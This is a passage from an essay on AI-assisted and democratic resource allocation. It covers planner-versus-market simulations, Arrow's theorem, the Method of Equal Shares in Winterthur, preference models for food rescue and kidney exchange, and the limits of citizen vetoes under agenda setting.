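Goldstein and Salib argue that even a perfect planner couldn't improve on a market without failures such as monopoly or pollution. They rely on a theorem that such a market reaches a Pareto-efficient result, in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Pareto efficiency is a weak test. In the two-town case, giving A all twelve units and giving each town six both pass, because moving a unit always hurts one of the towns. The theorem also doesn't show that a market would beat a perfect planner, only that the planner couldn't make everyone better off. Hayek (1948) himself objected that the theory of perfect competition assumes the conditions that competition is supposed to create. His argument from discovery is a better reason to prefer markets, because it applies when nobody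 knows the answer.

### A simulated contest

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a planner with two markets in the same invented economies, each with 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner set output from imperfect estimates of demand, using equations like those for steel and electricity. In the markets, firms responded to prices over ten rounds. One market also had smoother prices and more protection against shocks. The score combined eleven kinds of loss, including unmet need, inequality, corruption and pollution.

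| System | Average loss in ten main economies | Average loss in five further economies |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.102 | 0.110 |
| Ordinary market | 0.307 | 0.313 |
| Market with added protection | 0.268 | 0.270 |

The planner did better than the protected market in every economy, under all 25 sets of weights for the losses. A program that searched for conditions in which the planner would do worse found none, although it tried only eighteen steps for each type of economy.

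Fernández Salguero warns that this doesn't show planning is better, because several design choices favour the planner. In a typical run, about 41 per cent of the sectors had no firm assigned to them, and no firm could move in, although real entrepreneurs look for such gaps. The program also fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero, so corruption and political pressure could not make the planner abusive.

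The scoring contains another error in the planner's favour. The simulation counted all of a planner's output as available to final users. In the steel and electricity example, that would mean hospitals could have received all 112.5 tonnes of steel and power stations had needed none. In the markets, firms didn't have to buy materials from one another.

The simulation didn't test Hayek's claim about discovery because nobody in it could invent a product. Fernández Salguero proposes giving planners and firms the same technology and letting both search for new methods. If a planner outperformed the firms under those conditions, Hayek's followers would find the result much harder to dismiss.

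### Leaving a provider

Opponents of a single allocator also have a political argument, which would still apply if planners had perfect information. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished leaving an organisation from complaining to it. Voting is a form of complaint that works poorly for small minorities. Suppose 60 of a town's 1,000 residents need taxis that can carry a wheelchair. If everyone else votes for cheaper standard cars, the 60 lose. But if a firm needs only 50 regular customers to pay for an adapted taxi, it can serve them without persuading the other 940 residents.

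Leaving works only if an alternative exists and people can afford it. If the 60 residents can't pay the fares, they need a subsidy and must again ask for votes to get it. In Australia, older people can change the company that provides their care but not the algorithm that sets their budget. Hirschman also saw that the customers who care most about quality may be the first to leave. If the parents who would have complained about a school move their children elsewhere, the remaining pupils lose their best advocates.

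Dividing the economy among many allocators also makes it harder for a faction to capture all of it. Suppose a faction has a 5 per cent chance each year of capturing any given allocator. If one allocator runs everything, the faction has a 5 per cent chance of capturing the whole economy. If twenty independent allocators each run a twentieth of it, the faction has a 64 per cent chance of capturing at least one, but almost no chance of capturing them all. The average loss is the same, but a city whose fuel supplier is captured can turn to nineteen others. That benefit disappears if all twenty run on the same company's software and one attack can disable them together.

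An economy can have many allocators without using markets for everything. Transplant bodies, schools and local councils can each follow their own rules, which would preserve the differences Elster found. But a patient who distrusts one transplant body may still have nowhere else to go, and nobody would be responsible for a group that lost under every rule.

### Would markets and democracy survive advanced AI?

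Goldstein and Salib think markets and democracy could both last into the far future, even with AI far more capable than people. They expect AI to help markets by lowering the cost of checking quality, detecting fraud and enforcing contracts. It could also make the harm from pollution easier to measure and tax. One argument for democracy is that it pools the information of large numbers of voters. They think AI may weaken this argument, because accurate forecasts would be available without the voters. But elections would still let people correct mistakes, since voters can notice that things are going badly and remove the government without knowing the best policy.

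Goldstein and Salib's greatest concern about democracy is that AI systems are cheap to copy. If each copy had a vote, whoever could afford the most computing power could buy an election. They suggest denying votes to AI systems that act for a particular person, or limiting AI's total share of the vote. They add that many of these rules would have to be in a constitution, where an ordinary majority could not change them. Even a dispersed economy would therefore need some insulation from majority rule.

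Goldstein and Salib are less worried about monopoly. Standard Oil and U.S. Steel once had enormous advantages and don't dominate world markets today, and governments can break up companies that become too powerful. But an American court ordered Standard Oil's break-up in 1911, so it didn't lose its dominance through competition alone. They also think that a democracy could easily seize or regulate a company that owned all the AI labour. That is doubtful if the government relies on the company's systems to collect taxes, guard networks and advise ministers.

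### Markets made of agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, expect AI agents to trade with one another on a scale and at a speed that people can't supervise directly. They ask whether such a market arises by accident or by design, and how easily money and trouble can pass between it and the human economy, which they call its permeability. They expect the market to be accidental and highly permeable unless people change course. A completely sealed market would be safe but useless, because the agents couldn't buy anything that people wanted.

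One warning is the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in American share prices. A separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, might keep a similar failure from spreading to the ordinary economy. Automated overseers could freeze suspicious transactions and pass the hardest cases to people. But no single company or government can set how open the agent economy is to the ordinary one, since that depends on how everyone uses agents.

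Tomašev and colleagues also draw on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin to suggest a fairer way to share scarce things such as computing time. Everyone would start with the same amount of the agents' currency. Suppose Ana and Ben have 100 credits each and their agents bid for two holiday flats. Ana gets the beach flat for 60 and Ben gets the city flat for 40. The result is fair by Dworkin's standard if neither would rather have the other's flat and remaining credits.

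Equal credits wouldn't guarantee equal results, because a better agent might bid more cleverly. Tomašev and colleagues cite early studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users, and they fear that wealthy people would buy better agents and use them to become wealthier still. If one person starts with twice as much as another and gains 10 per cent in each round of trading while the other gains 5, the first will have about five times as much as the second after twenty rounds, which agents might complete before either person checked on them.

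Someone would have to decide how many credits people receive, how often to renew them and how to check that nobody claims them twice. A designed market like this therefore has much in common with delegation.

### Who writes the rules of a market?

Ordinary markets also depend on rules that somebody chose, such as bankruptcy law. Suppose a company has £60 million left and owes £50 million to a bank, £20 million to its workers and £30 million to customers who paid in advance.

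| Rule | Bank | Workers | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank first | £50m | £4m | £6m |
| Equal share of each debt | £30m | £12m | £18m |
| Workers first | £25m | £20m | £15m |

A court that applies one of these rules is an allocator, like the authority with twelve units. Property law determines who may sell the water under a field, and tax law determines how much of the price the seller keeps. If allocation is left to the market, someone still has to set the rules, but they have different things to decide.

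Hayek accepted that markets need such laws. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) and later books, he replied that a democracy can govern general rules more easily than specific allocations. A parliament can debate a bankruptcy law that will apply to unknown companies for decades, but it can't sensibly debate how many pigs farmers should raise this year, so it would leave that decision to officials. People can also be more impartial about a general rule, as Dapprich argued about redundancy, because a voter doesn't know whether she will one day be a bankrupt company's worker, its customer or a shareholder in its bank.

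This is a good reason to prefer general rules, but an allocator can follow general rules too. For example, the rule "largest total, but at least three units for each town" doesn't single out any town. The bankruptcy law is easier to debate because voters can't see who will gain from it. In the two-town case, everyone can see who will gain, so a vote on the rule is in effect a vote on the split.

The same can happen to the rules of a market. A wealthy family already knows what an inheritance tax would cost it, and AI could soon give every household a similar forecast for every proposed change in the law. A parliament could make those forecasts less useful by passing rules that take effect ten years later, because fewer voters can predict whether they will gain or lose that far ahead.

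## Can citizens' judgements be turned into one rule?

Whether people vote on a bankruptcy law or an allocator's objective, somebody has to combine thousands of different answers into one decision. The case for delegation depends on this most, because Parson's Max needs a single discount rate and a single weight for the worst-off, however much voters disagree about them. The case for independent agencies also depends on it, because Tucker would give a task to an unelected agency only if the public had broadly settled the task's purpose.

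Participatory planning leaves more room for disagreement. Councils write their own proposals, and members of Benanav's boards can back the same project for different reasons, but they still have to vote. Opponents of a single allocator rely on agreement least, since people who want different shoes can buy different shoes. If citizens' judgements could not be combined fairly, that would be a reason to make as few collective decisions as possible.

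### A majority against every rule

Imagine a country that has to choose a principle for sharing out public money. Three groups of equal size rank the options differently.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Need | Equal shares | Contribution |
| 2 | Equal shares | Contribution | Need |
| 3 | Contribution | Need | Equal shares |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer need over equal shares, so need wins that vote by two to one. Groups 1 and 2 prefer equal shares over contribution. But groups 2 and 3 prefer contribution over need. Whichever principle the country adopts, two-thirds of its people would rather have one of the others. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in 1785.

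If the country votes on two principles at a time, whoever sets the order can decide the result. A chair who favours contribution puts need against equal shares first. Need wins and then loses to contribution. A chair with a different favourite can make it win by holding it back until the last vote. A machine that knew everyone's ranking wouldn't help, because no principle would beat both of the others in a majority vote.

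Clear cycles seem to be rare in large elections, but they are hard to avoid when people vote directly on their own shares. Suppose three towns of equal size are dividing twelve units, and each wants as many as it can get. An equal split loses to six, six and none, because the first two towns gain. That split loses to seven, none and five, because the first and third towns gain. Any split can lose this way, since at least one town has units that the other two can vote to take. This is another reason to vote on principles instead of shares, although the example of the three groups shows that voting on principles can produce cycles too.

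### Arrow's theorem

The American economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the problem goes beyond majority voting. His theorem, which he published in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) and later revised, is about methods that take each person's ranking of the options and produce one ranking for society. It applies to any finite group of two or more people choosing among at least three options. In its standard form, it asks for three things:

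- The method works for every possible combination of individual rankings, and always produces a complete ranking without cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, society ranks it higher too.
- Society's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on their opinion of a third.

Arrow proved that only a dictatorship meets all three conditions. A dictatorship here means that one particular person's preference between any two options becomes society's, whatever everyone else thinks.

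Voting on two options at a time meets the second and third conditions but fails the first, because it can produce a cycle. The Borda count never produces a cycle but fails the third condition. With three options, it gives 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second place and none for third. Suppose three residents rank need first, equal shares second and contribution third, and two rank equal shares first, contribution second and need third. Equal shares wins with 7 points, ahead of need with 6 and contribution with 2.

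Now somebody withdraws contribution, which had no chance of winning. Three of the five residents prefer need to equal shares, so need wins, although nobody has changed their mind about either principle. An official who can add or remove a hopeless option can therefore sometimes change the winner.

### What the theorem leaves possible

Arrow's result rules out one combination of desirable properties, but people can give up part of that combination without losing much, so the result doesn't make democratic decisions impossible or arbitrary.

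Citizens often don't need a method that works for every possible combination of rankings. If they are choosing a limit on waiting times, someone who wants four weeks will usually prefer eight to twelve, and someone who wants twelve will usually prefer eight to four. When every voter likes a limit less the further it is from their favourite in either direction, the middle voter's favourite can't lose to any other limit in a majority vote. This works for Parson's four numbers if citizens vote on them one at a time. If parties offer packages of all four, cycles can return, because a voter might accept a higher discount rate in exchange for more weight on the environment.

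People can also supply more information than a ranking. In Dapprich's redundancy vote, rankings would record only that nine workers prefer one outcome and one prefers the other, but a weighted sum would also count how much the tenth worker loses. Somebody has to decide how to compare one worker's loss with another's gain, and workers have a reason to exaggerate. Voting methods generally can't remove that temptation. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that any method without an element of chance that picks one winner from three or more possible winners is either a dictatorship or sometimes rewards insincere voting.

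Choosing the method is a form of power. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) models an AI system as a voting method in which the system's stakeholders are the voters and its possible outputs are the candidates. The model leaves out the company that develops the system, because the company designs the method and so has a kind of influence that no voter has. A ministry that could choose between the Borda count and votes on pairs would have the same kind of influence. In the Democracy Levels, that choice is part of metagovernance.

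### Giving each voter part of the budget

When people vote on a budget, several projects can win, so a minority could get some of what it wants. But the usual method funds the most popular projects until the money runs out, which often leaves the minority with nothing.

Ten residents have £100,000 to spend. Six approve of projects A1 and A2, which cost £50,000 each, and four approve of project B, which costs £40,000. A1 and A2 get six votes each and use the whole budget, although four of the ten residents wanted neither.

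The Method of Equal Shares, which the computer scientist Dominik Peters and colleagues devised, gives each resident an imaginary account with 10 units of money in it. A project wins only if its supporters can pay for it from their accounts.

1. The six supporters of A1 have 60 between them. They pay 50, or about 8.33 each, and keep about 1.67 each.
2. The same six want A2, but they have only 10 left, so they can't afford it.
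3. The four supporters of B have 40 and spend all of it on B.

The residents get A1 and B, and 10 is left over. A1 and A2 were tied at the start, so somebody also needs a way to break the tie.

Residents can score projects instead of just approving them. Each supporter then pays a price *q* for every point they gave, or whatever they have left if that is less. For a project with cost *c*, the program finds the *q* at which

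*c* = sum over voters of min(*q* × score, money left)

and it buys the project with the lowest *q* first. People who like a project more therefore pay more of its cost.

Equal Shares also gives up some total approval for fairness. In this example it satisfies ten approvals, while counting votes satisfies twelve, six for each funded project. Equal Shares can also leave money unspent. If B cost 45, its supporters couldn't afford it, and the method would stop after A1 with half the budget left. Either A2 or B would fit into that half, so the rule for spending leftovers would decide which one is funded.

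Yang and Scheurer note in *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) that cities in Poland and Switzerland have used the method. It suits budgets made up of separate projects better than rules that apply to everyone, because a country can't give each group of voters its own discount rate. The three groups in the cycle could still divide a public fund into thirds and share out one part by need, one equally and one by contribution, but they couldn't divide a single kidney this way.

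### A culture committee in Winterthur

A foundation in the Swiss city of Winterthur invites residents to give away about 400,000 francs a year to cultural projects. In 2024 its committee allocated half the money by Equal Shares and half through group discussion. Some members weren't sure whether to vote for what they liked or for what the city needed.

Yang and Scheurer helped design a system for 2025 that let members do both. The 38 members agreed on eight aims, including support for newcomers, and weighted them by distributing points. Curiosity and learning received the most weight, at 19 per cent, and tradition and history the least, at 6 per cent. Members also voted on how much of the budget the aims should control. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent, but the average was almost exactly half, so the committee chose half.

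On the decision day, half the budget went into equal imaginary accounts for the members, and the rest went into eight larger accounts for the aims. In the morning, small groups discussed which projects served each aim and awarded points on its behalf. In the afternoon, each member distributed 20 points among projects they supported. A program then funded projects whose cost could be covered jointly by the member and aim accounts supporting them. A puppet theatre that travels by bicycle received 14,893 francs with support from both kinds of account, and neither kind would have been enough alone. Members could inspect receipts showing who had paid for what.

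The committee funded 43 of 121 proposals. Yang and Scheurer compared this with what simple counting would have produced from the same points.

| Method | Projects funded | Average grant in francs |
|---|---|---|
| Members' points, most popular first | 35 | 10,855 |
| Groups' points, most popular first | 33 | 11,476 |
| Komitee Equal Shares | 43 | 8,812 |

More small projects won under the new method, as its designers intended. But the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from Equal Shares, because the new method used both sets of points and each alternative used only one. A simple count of both sets together would have been a better comparison.

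Yang and Scheurer also scored how well each portfolio served the eight aims. The actual portfolio scored 86, and the alternatives scored 71 and 68.5. The score rises with the number of projects, so this mostly repeats the first result. Divided by the number of projects, the score is about 2 for all three.

Members might have assigned their points differently under simple counting. Of the 32 who answered a survey, ten said the method had influenced their decisions. One had stopped giving individual votes to personal favourites, and another had ignored projects that seemed to have no chance. Members had seen the groups' results before they voted. They were much more likely to support projects that several other groups had backed, but less likely to support a project whose group support was unexpectedly high, perhaps because they thought it would win anyway. Their points therefore reflected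 guesses about other people as well as their own judgements.

Several members didn't understand how the program reached its result, partly because the organisers presented it in a hurry at the end of the day. The receipts could in principle let anyone check the calculation, which is an advantage over most learned models. But the committee was small and largely self-selected. The organisers drew 250 names by lot, 42 people accepted, and about 60 per cent of the final members had a university-level education. The members were choosing among cultural projects, where a bad decision does limited harm.

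### Learning a rule from people's choices

A committee can spend a day on 121 projects once a year. But staff at 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, each handled more than 100 food donations on a busy day and had to decide quickly which organisation should receive each one. Convenience influenced many of those decisions, and 20 per cent of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations.

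Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, tried to let people design a rule without being present for each decision. They built a computer model of each participant's views and had the models vote.

To build a model, they asked the participant to choose between pairs of possible recipients. One pantry might be 2 miles from the donor in an area where 10 per cent of people are poor, and another 8 miles away in an area where 40 per cent are. If the participant picks the second, she accepts 6 extra miles to reach an area with a poverty rate 30 percentage points higher, so each point is worth at least 0.2 miles to her. If she wouldn't accept 12 extra miles for the same difference, each point is worth less than 0.4 miles. Further answers narrow the range, and a program finds the weights that best fit all her answers.

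Participants could also write down their own weights, compare the two models and keep the one they thought represented them better. For each donation, every model ranked the possible recipients, and the system combined the rankings with a Borda count. Staff saw the top recommendations with an explanation and made the final decision.

Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff took part. Of the 23 who started, 15 completed every individual session over the year. When Lee and colleagues tested the combined rule on past donations, it distributed food more fairly than the staff had, without making deliveries less efficient. Building the models also revealed inconsistencies in how the charity's managers made decisions. The test used old data, so it couldn't show whether volunteers would accept the new journeys.

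The people who ate the food did not have models of their own. Lee and colleagues relied on staff at the recipient organisations to represent them, partly because these clients knew little about how the deliveries worked and the charity didn't have their contact details. The researchers also chose which facts the models could use, selecting those that participants in an earlier study had often mentioned and for which there was reliable data.

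This division of labour is common. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 papers on participatory AI and found that most projects asked people about particular settings without letting them make the main design decisions. Some used other people or algorithms to stand in for those affected. Most of these projects would be near the bottom of the Democracy Levels. WeBuildAI went further because its participants' weights produced the ranking, but the charity's staff could still ignore it.

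### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Some kidney patients have a relative who is willing to donate but isn't a match. In a kidney exchange, such pairs swap donors, and a computer searches for the combination of swaps that allows the most transplants. Sometimes two combinations allow the same number. For example, a patient with type A blood and a type B donor could swap with either of two type B patients who have type A donors, but not with both.

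Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked the public how to break such ties. They first asked 100 people which facts about a patient should count. Age came up 80 times, health-related behaviour such as drinking 53 times and general health 44 times. Having dependants came up 18 times and a criminal record 9 times, so the researchers kept only the first three.

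Another 289 people then chose between eight imaginary patients in all 28 possible pairs. A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank won 94 per cent of comparisons. A healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank won 56 per cent, and a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had skin cancer won 44 per cent.

Freedman and colleagues used the answers to estimate weights for the eight types of patient and then simulated an exchange. The exact weights hardly mattered as long as the order of the eight stayed the same. But having an order at all significantly raised or lowered the chances of patients with hard-to-match combinations of blood types, depending on their priority.

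This is reassuring about small errors in a public survey, but it depends on using the weights only as tie-breakers. In the two-town case, a small change in a weight could send every unit to the other town. In the kidney program, the researchers themselves made the more important choice, which was to always put three transplants ahead of two, whoever the patients were.

The survey question also affected the result. Freedman and colleagues gave age as an example, which probably led more people to name it. They thought perhaps 30 people would have accepted a criminal record as relevant if asked directly. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) cites earlier research in which members of the public did treat dependants and criminal records as morally relevant. Freedman and colleagues presented their study as a proof of concept, and said a real exchange would need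 to involve doctors, policymakers and patients.

### Do people give the same answer twice?

A model of someone's values is useful only if the person would give similar answers next week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by repeating the same kidney questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Thirty people took part in one study and 82 in another. The researchers changed the order of the patients and their details, but not the details themselves.

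People hardly ever changed their answers on pairs of patients where nearly everyone agreed on the right one. On controversial pairs, they departed from their usual choice about 10 to 18 per cent of the time on average. They also changed their answers more on pairs they found difficult. Models built from different sessions with the same person made significantly different predictions.

Random changes in people's answers matter less in a large group. In one controversial pair, 53 per cent of answers favoured one patient and 47 per cent the other. If everybody had a fixed view but gave the opposite answer by chance 14 per cent of the time, the result would still be about 52 to 48. With a split that close, however, a panel of 15 people could easily reach the opposite result. Boerstler and colleagues didn't test whether group results were stable. Asking each panel member the controversial questions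 several times would help, and would also show organisers when someone was undecided.

But more questions mean more work for participants. The second study described each patient by five facts, each with four to six possible values. That allows 2,880 different patients and more than four million pairs, too many for anyone to compare. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) notes that an accurate model often needs so many comparisons that the task becomes onerous and expensive. The paper examines active learning, which uses earlier answers to choose the next question that should reveal the most.

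Models can also use votes that people have already cast. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) proposes this for groups that vote repeatedly but whose members don't always attend. A program uses the options an absent member approved before to estimate how much weight she gives to aims such as low cost or feasibility. It then predicts which of today's options she would approve and adds that prediction to the count.

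Predicting absent people's votes from their past votes could help the single parents and night workers who miss planning meetings. It works least well for people who have never been able to attend, since they have no past votes to learn from. It would also misrepresent anyone who had changed their mind or stayed away in protest. Sending people their predicted votes before the count, with time to change them, would deal with many of these cases.

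### A rule designed to win votes

WeBuildAI started with what participants already thought. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) looked instead for a rule that people would vote for after trying it in an investment game with real money. They worked mainly at the AI company DeepMind.

Four players received coins in each of ten rounds. One player always got 10 coins, and the other three each got the same amount, between 2 and 10 depending on the group. Players could keep their coins or put them into a common fund. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a rule then divided it among the players.

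Say the richest player puts in 5 of 10 coins, and the other three each put in all 4 of theirs. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2. Koster and colleagues used three standard rules for dividing it.

| Rule | Richest player gets back | Each of the others gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian: in proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

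Each rule had a weakness. Under equal shares, players could benefit from the fund without contributing, and contributions fell over time. The libertarian rule encouraged players to contribute but left the original inequality in place. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players learned to contribute more, but the richest didn't. In this example, the richest player would put in 5 coins and get back fewer than 4.

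Koster and colleagues then used AI to search for a more popular rule. They recorded people playing and trained neural networks to imitate how those people invested and voted. A second AI system tested a rule on these simulated players and adjusted it to win more of their votes. The researchers tried the adjusted rule on new human players, used the data to improve the simulated players, and repeated the process.

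The resulting rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. New groups played ten rounds under this rule and ten under a rival, then voted on which to use in the final rounds.

| Rival | Votes for the AI-designed rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
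| Rule designed for purely self-interested simulated players | 57.2% |
| Human referees trained for about an hour | 63.3% |

Different people voted in each contest, but the AI-designed rule beat every rival overall, so there was no sign of a cycle at the top. Against the liberal egalitarian rule, it won 64.5 per cent of votes when everyone started with the same number of coins, but 47.4 per cent under the greatest inequality. The second result was too close to half for the researchers to say which rule people preferred.

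The rule designed for self-interested players failed. It gave most of the fund to the three poorer players, who could outvote the richest one. But the richest player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone less to share, and even these groups preferred the other rule. So data about how people really behave made a difference, at least when players started out unequal.

A national economy differs from this game in ways that affect the result. Players were strangers who spent less than half an hour together in groups of four, and in unequal groups, three of the four were poorer. They couldn't hide their coins, form parties or leave for another group. Everyone was able to contribute, so nobody voted on how the rule would treat a person too ill to work. A system that paid almost nothing to people who contributed little could be popular in the game but cruel to people who can't work.

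If the goal is to win votes, the larger of two towns could also leave the smaller with nothing, as it could with a panel that mirrors the population. More realistic players wouldn't fix this. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of majority tyranny and suggest building protection for minorities into the objective. They also say that their results don't support government by AI, and that elected officials should decide whether to use a rule that AI has helped to design.

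### Setting the weights for donated lungs

The United States has used public judgements in its rule for allocating donor lungs. Since March 2023, each patient waiting for a transplant has received a score out of 100 for each available lung.

| Consideration | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Risk of dying without a transplant | 25 |
| Chance of surviving after a transplant | 25 |
| Being a child | 20 |
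| Biological disadvantages, such as blood type or height | 15 |
| Ease of getting the lung to the patient | 10 |
| Having previously donated an organ | 5 |

Before setting these weights, the national transplant network asked patients, families, transplant professionals and other members of the public to compare the considerations in pairs. A committee used the answers alongside simulations and its members' own judgement, so the public informed the decision without making it.

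The score combines several of Elster's principles. The first line rewards need and the second rewards the best outcome, so a patient who is close to death but likely to survive the operation scores well on both. Weighting the two lines equally is a compromise that people could argue about without knowing any medicine.

The first serious problem was in a detail that few of those people could have assessed. Patients with type O blood can normally receive lungs only from type O donors, but other patients can receive those lungs too. The old system usually offered a lung to patients with the donor's blood type before other compatible patients. The new score ranked all compatible patients together. Type O patients then received fewer transplants than they should have, and in September 2023 the network changed the blood-type points in their favour.

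This went wrong without anyone having to change their mind about the importance of blood type. The formula that turned a patient's blood type into points didn't serve the goal behind the weights. The network found the mistake by monitoring transplants after the change, and could correct it within months because the rule could be amended.

### From votes to metrics at Optimism

Optimism, a blockchain network, has moved from votes on individual cases towards formulas. Its Retro Funding programme rewards software and other projects after they have proved useful to the network. In the early rounds, selected community members known as badgeholders voted on individual projects. According to *The Legitimacy Engine*, an essay on funding in blockchain communities, they faced hundreds of applications, and many badgeholders stopped investigating and voted for founders they had met or names they recognised.

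In a 2024 Optimism round, badgeholders voted on metrics instead. They chose which measures of activity should count and how much, and a formula applied their choices to every project. Later rounds delegated more of the evaluation to algorithms.

It saves a lot of reading, and developers no longer need to be well known among the voters. But *The Legitimacy Engine* criticises the programme for relying mainly on gas fees, which users pay to have the network process their transactions. An exchange might generate £1,000 in fees a day, while an equally useful security tool generates none because it runs on developers' own computers. A formula based only on fees would give everything to the exchange. Developers could also design products to generate more transactions than users need, which would be another example of Goodhart's law.

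The essay's author took part in another scheme, Deep Funding, which tries to keep human judgement without asking people to assess everything. Expert jurors compare pairs of contributions to Ethereum, a larger blockchain, and say how much more credit one deserves than the other. Machine-learning models extend their answers across more than 40,000 links between pieces of software. Deep Funding resembles WeBuildAI, except that its models learn from a panel of experts chosen by nomination, invitation or application.

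*The Legitimacy Engine* reports that the organisers had collected only about 600 answers after a year, and that 64.5 per cent of the comparisons had an answer from just one juror. This was too little data to tell which model best reflected the jurors' judgement. The essay proposes that 30 to 50 people chosen by lot agree on the principles. Each voter's AI agent would then read the applications and recommend which to fund, and the voter would approve or reject its advice. For the smallest payments, where even that would take too long, the agents would decide alone. Voters would check samples of these decisions and take back any that involved a large sum or conflicted with the agreed principles.

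## Can citizens veto or overrule the system?

Even a rule that citizens carefully helped to write will sometimes produce results they reject. Their options then depend on whether they can object to a single result, to the rule itself or to the system's continued operation.

### Appeals, vetoes, halts and expiry dates

Suppose an allocator decides how many hours of help disabled people get at home. Everyone used to get eight hours a week. Under a new rule, people who live alone get ten and people who live with a relative get six.

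| Power | Who uses it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Individual appeal | A woman whose son has moved out, although her record still lists him | Her hours rise from six to ten, and the rule stays the same |
| Collective veto | A majority of voters, or a jury drawn by lot | The rule falls, and everyone goes back to eight hours |
| Temporary halt | An inspector, a court or a set number of citizens | The software makes no new decisions for thirty days, and people keep the hours they have |
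| Expiry date | Nobody has to object | The rule lapses after two years unless parliament or the voters renew it |

The woman wins her appeal because the software had a fact wrong. A man whose record is correct, but whose sister works nights and can't help him, would lose the same appeal because his complaint is about the rule. If 5,000 people were in his position, each of their appeals would fail. Vetoing the rule would settle the matter for all of them, but it would also take two hours a week from everybody who lives alone.

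A halt is most useful when an error is spreading and nobody yet knows the cause. But a patient who leaves hospital on the second day of the halt would get no help for four weeks, unless the halt includes an interim rule, such as eight hours of help for every newcomer.

With an expiry date, a rule's supporters must organise to renew it, instead of its opponents having to organise to repeal it. That helps people who are too ill or too scattered to campaign. But it also gives lobbyists a new opening every two years, and promises can lapse before they are fulfilled. Town B needed three years of deliveries to recover the cost of its reservoir, so a rule that might lapse after two would not have persuaded its residents to build.

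*Democracy as a Governance Algorithm* (Staunæs, 2026) makes the power to interrupt a system part of the definition of democracy. In its speculative scheme, the people an algorithm governs must be able to halt it, inspect it, copy and alter it, and rewrite it in public. Inspection by experts isn't enough. These powers are subject to a higher rule that no decision may wear down the systems that keep people alive, such as the climate, power grids and schools. A majority could therefore veto a plan for the grid unless the veto would let the grid collapse.

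That is a sensible limit, but somebody has to decide when a veto would go too far. Staunæs sees this problem in Isaac Asimov's science fiction, where robots must protect humanity as a whole, so whoever defines harm to humanity is the hidden ruler. An engineer who could declare any veto a danger to the grid would have much the same power.

### When somebody else writes the proposal

Even a veto that nobody can override may give citizens little control. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, showed why with a model of local budget referendums. An official who wants to spend as much as possible, the "agenda setter", drafts a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, the law sets a fallback, such as last year's budget or no budget at all.

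Suppose a country votes on how much of its output to invest instead of consuming. A machine drafts the only proposal, and if the proposal fails, the country invests 20 per cent. Five citizens have different ideal shares, and each votes for whichever option is closer to their own. The machine's objective function rewards growth, so it proposes the highest share that can win, which is 79 per cent.

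| Citizen's ideal share | Distance from the fallback of 20 | Distance from the proposal of 79 | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 49 | No |
| 40 | 20 | 39 | No |
| 50 | 30 | 29 | Yes |
| 60 | 40 | 19 | Yes |
| 70 | 50 | 9 | Yes |

The proposal passes by three votes to two, although nobody wanted to invest as much as 79 per cent. The middle citizen wants 50 per cent and slightly prefers the proposal, which is 29 points away, to the fallback of 20, which is 30 points away. If *m* is the middle citizen's ideal and *r* is a fallback below it, the machine can get any proposal between *r* and 2*m* − *r* passed. Here the upper limit is 2 × 50 − 20 = 80 per cent.

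| Fallback | Highest share the machine can get |
|---|---|
| 0 | Just under 100 |
| 20 | Just under 80 |
| 45 | Just under 55 |
| 50 | 50 |
| 79 | 79 |

With a fallback of 45 per cent, the machine has to stay between 45 and 55, close to what the middle citizen wants. A veto is therefore stronger when citizens find the fallback acceptable. A fallback of zero would let the machine get approval to invest almost everything, though people who distrust it might prefer that fallback because it could then invest nothing without their consent. Romer and Rosenthal likewise found that a large majority of voters can be better off when an official may levy some tax without their approval than when every tax needs it.

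The last row of the table shows a different danger. Many budgets use last year's level as the fallback. If the machine gets 79 per cent in the first year, that becomes the fallback for the second, and the machine can keep it by proposing nothing, which leaves citizens with no proposal to veto.

Old laws can also set the fallback arbitrarily. In Oregon in the 1970s, a school board needed voters' approval only for a budget above a legal limit, and if they refused, it could still spend up to that limit. Romer and Rosenthal describe the limit, slightly simplified, as a base tied to the district's spending in 1916, plus 6 per cent for every year since. A base of $10,000 would have grown to about $370,000 by 1978, and a base of $20,000 to about $740,000. Two districts with identical schools and voters could therefore have had very different bargaining positions because they spent different amounts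 in 1916.

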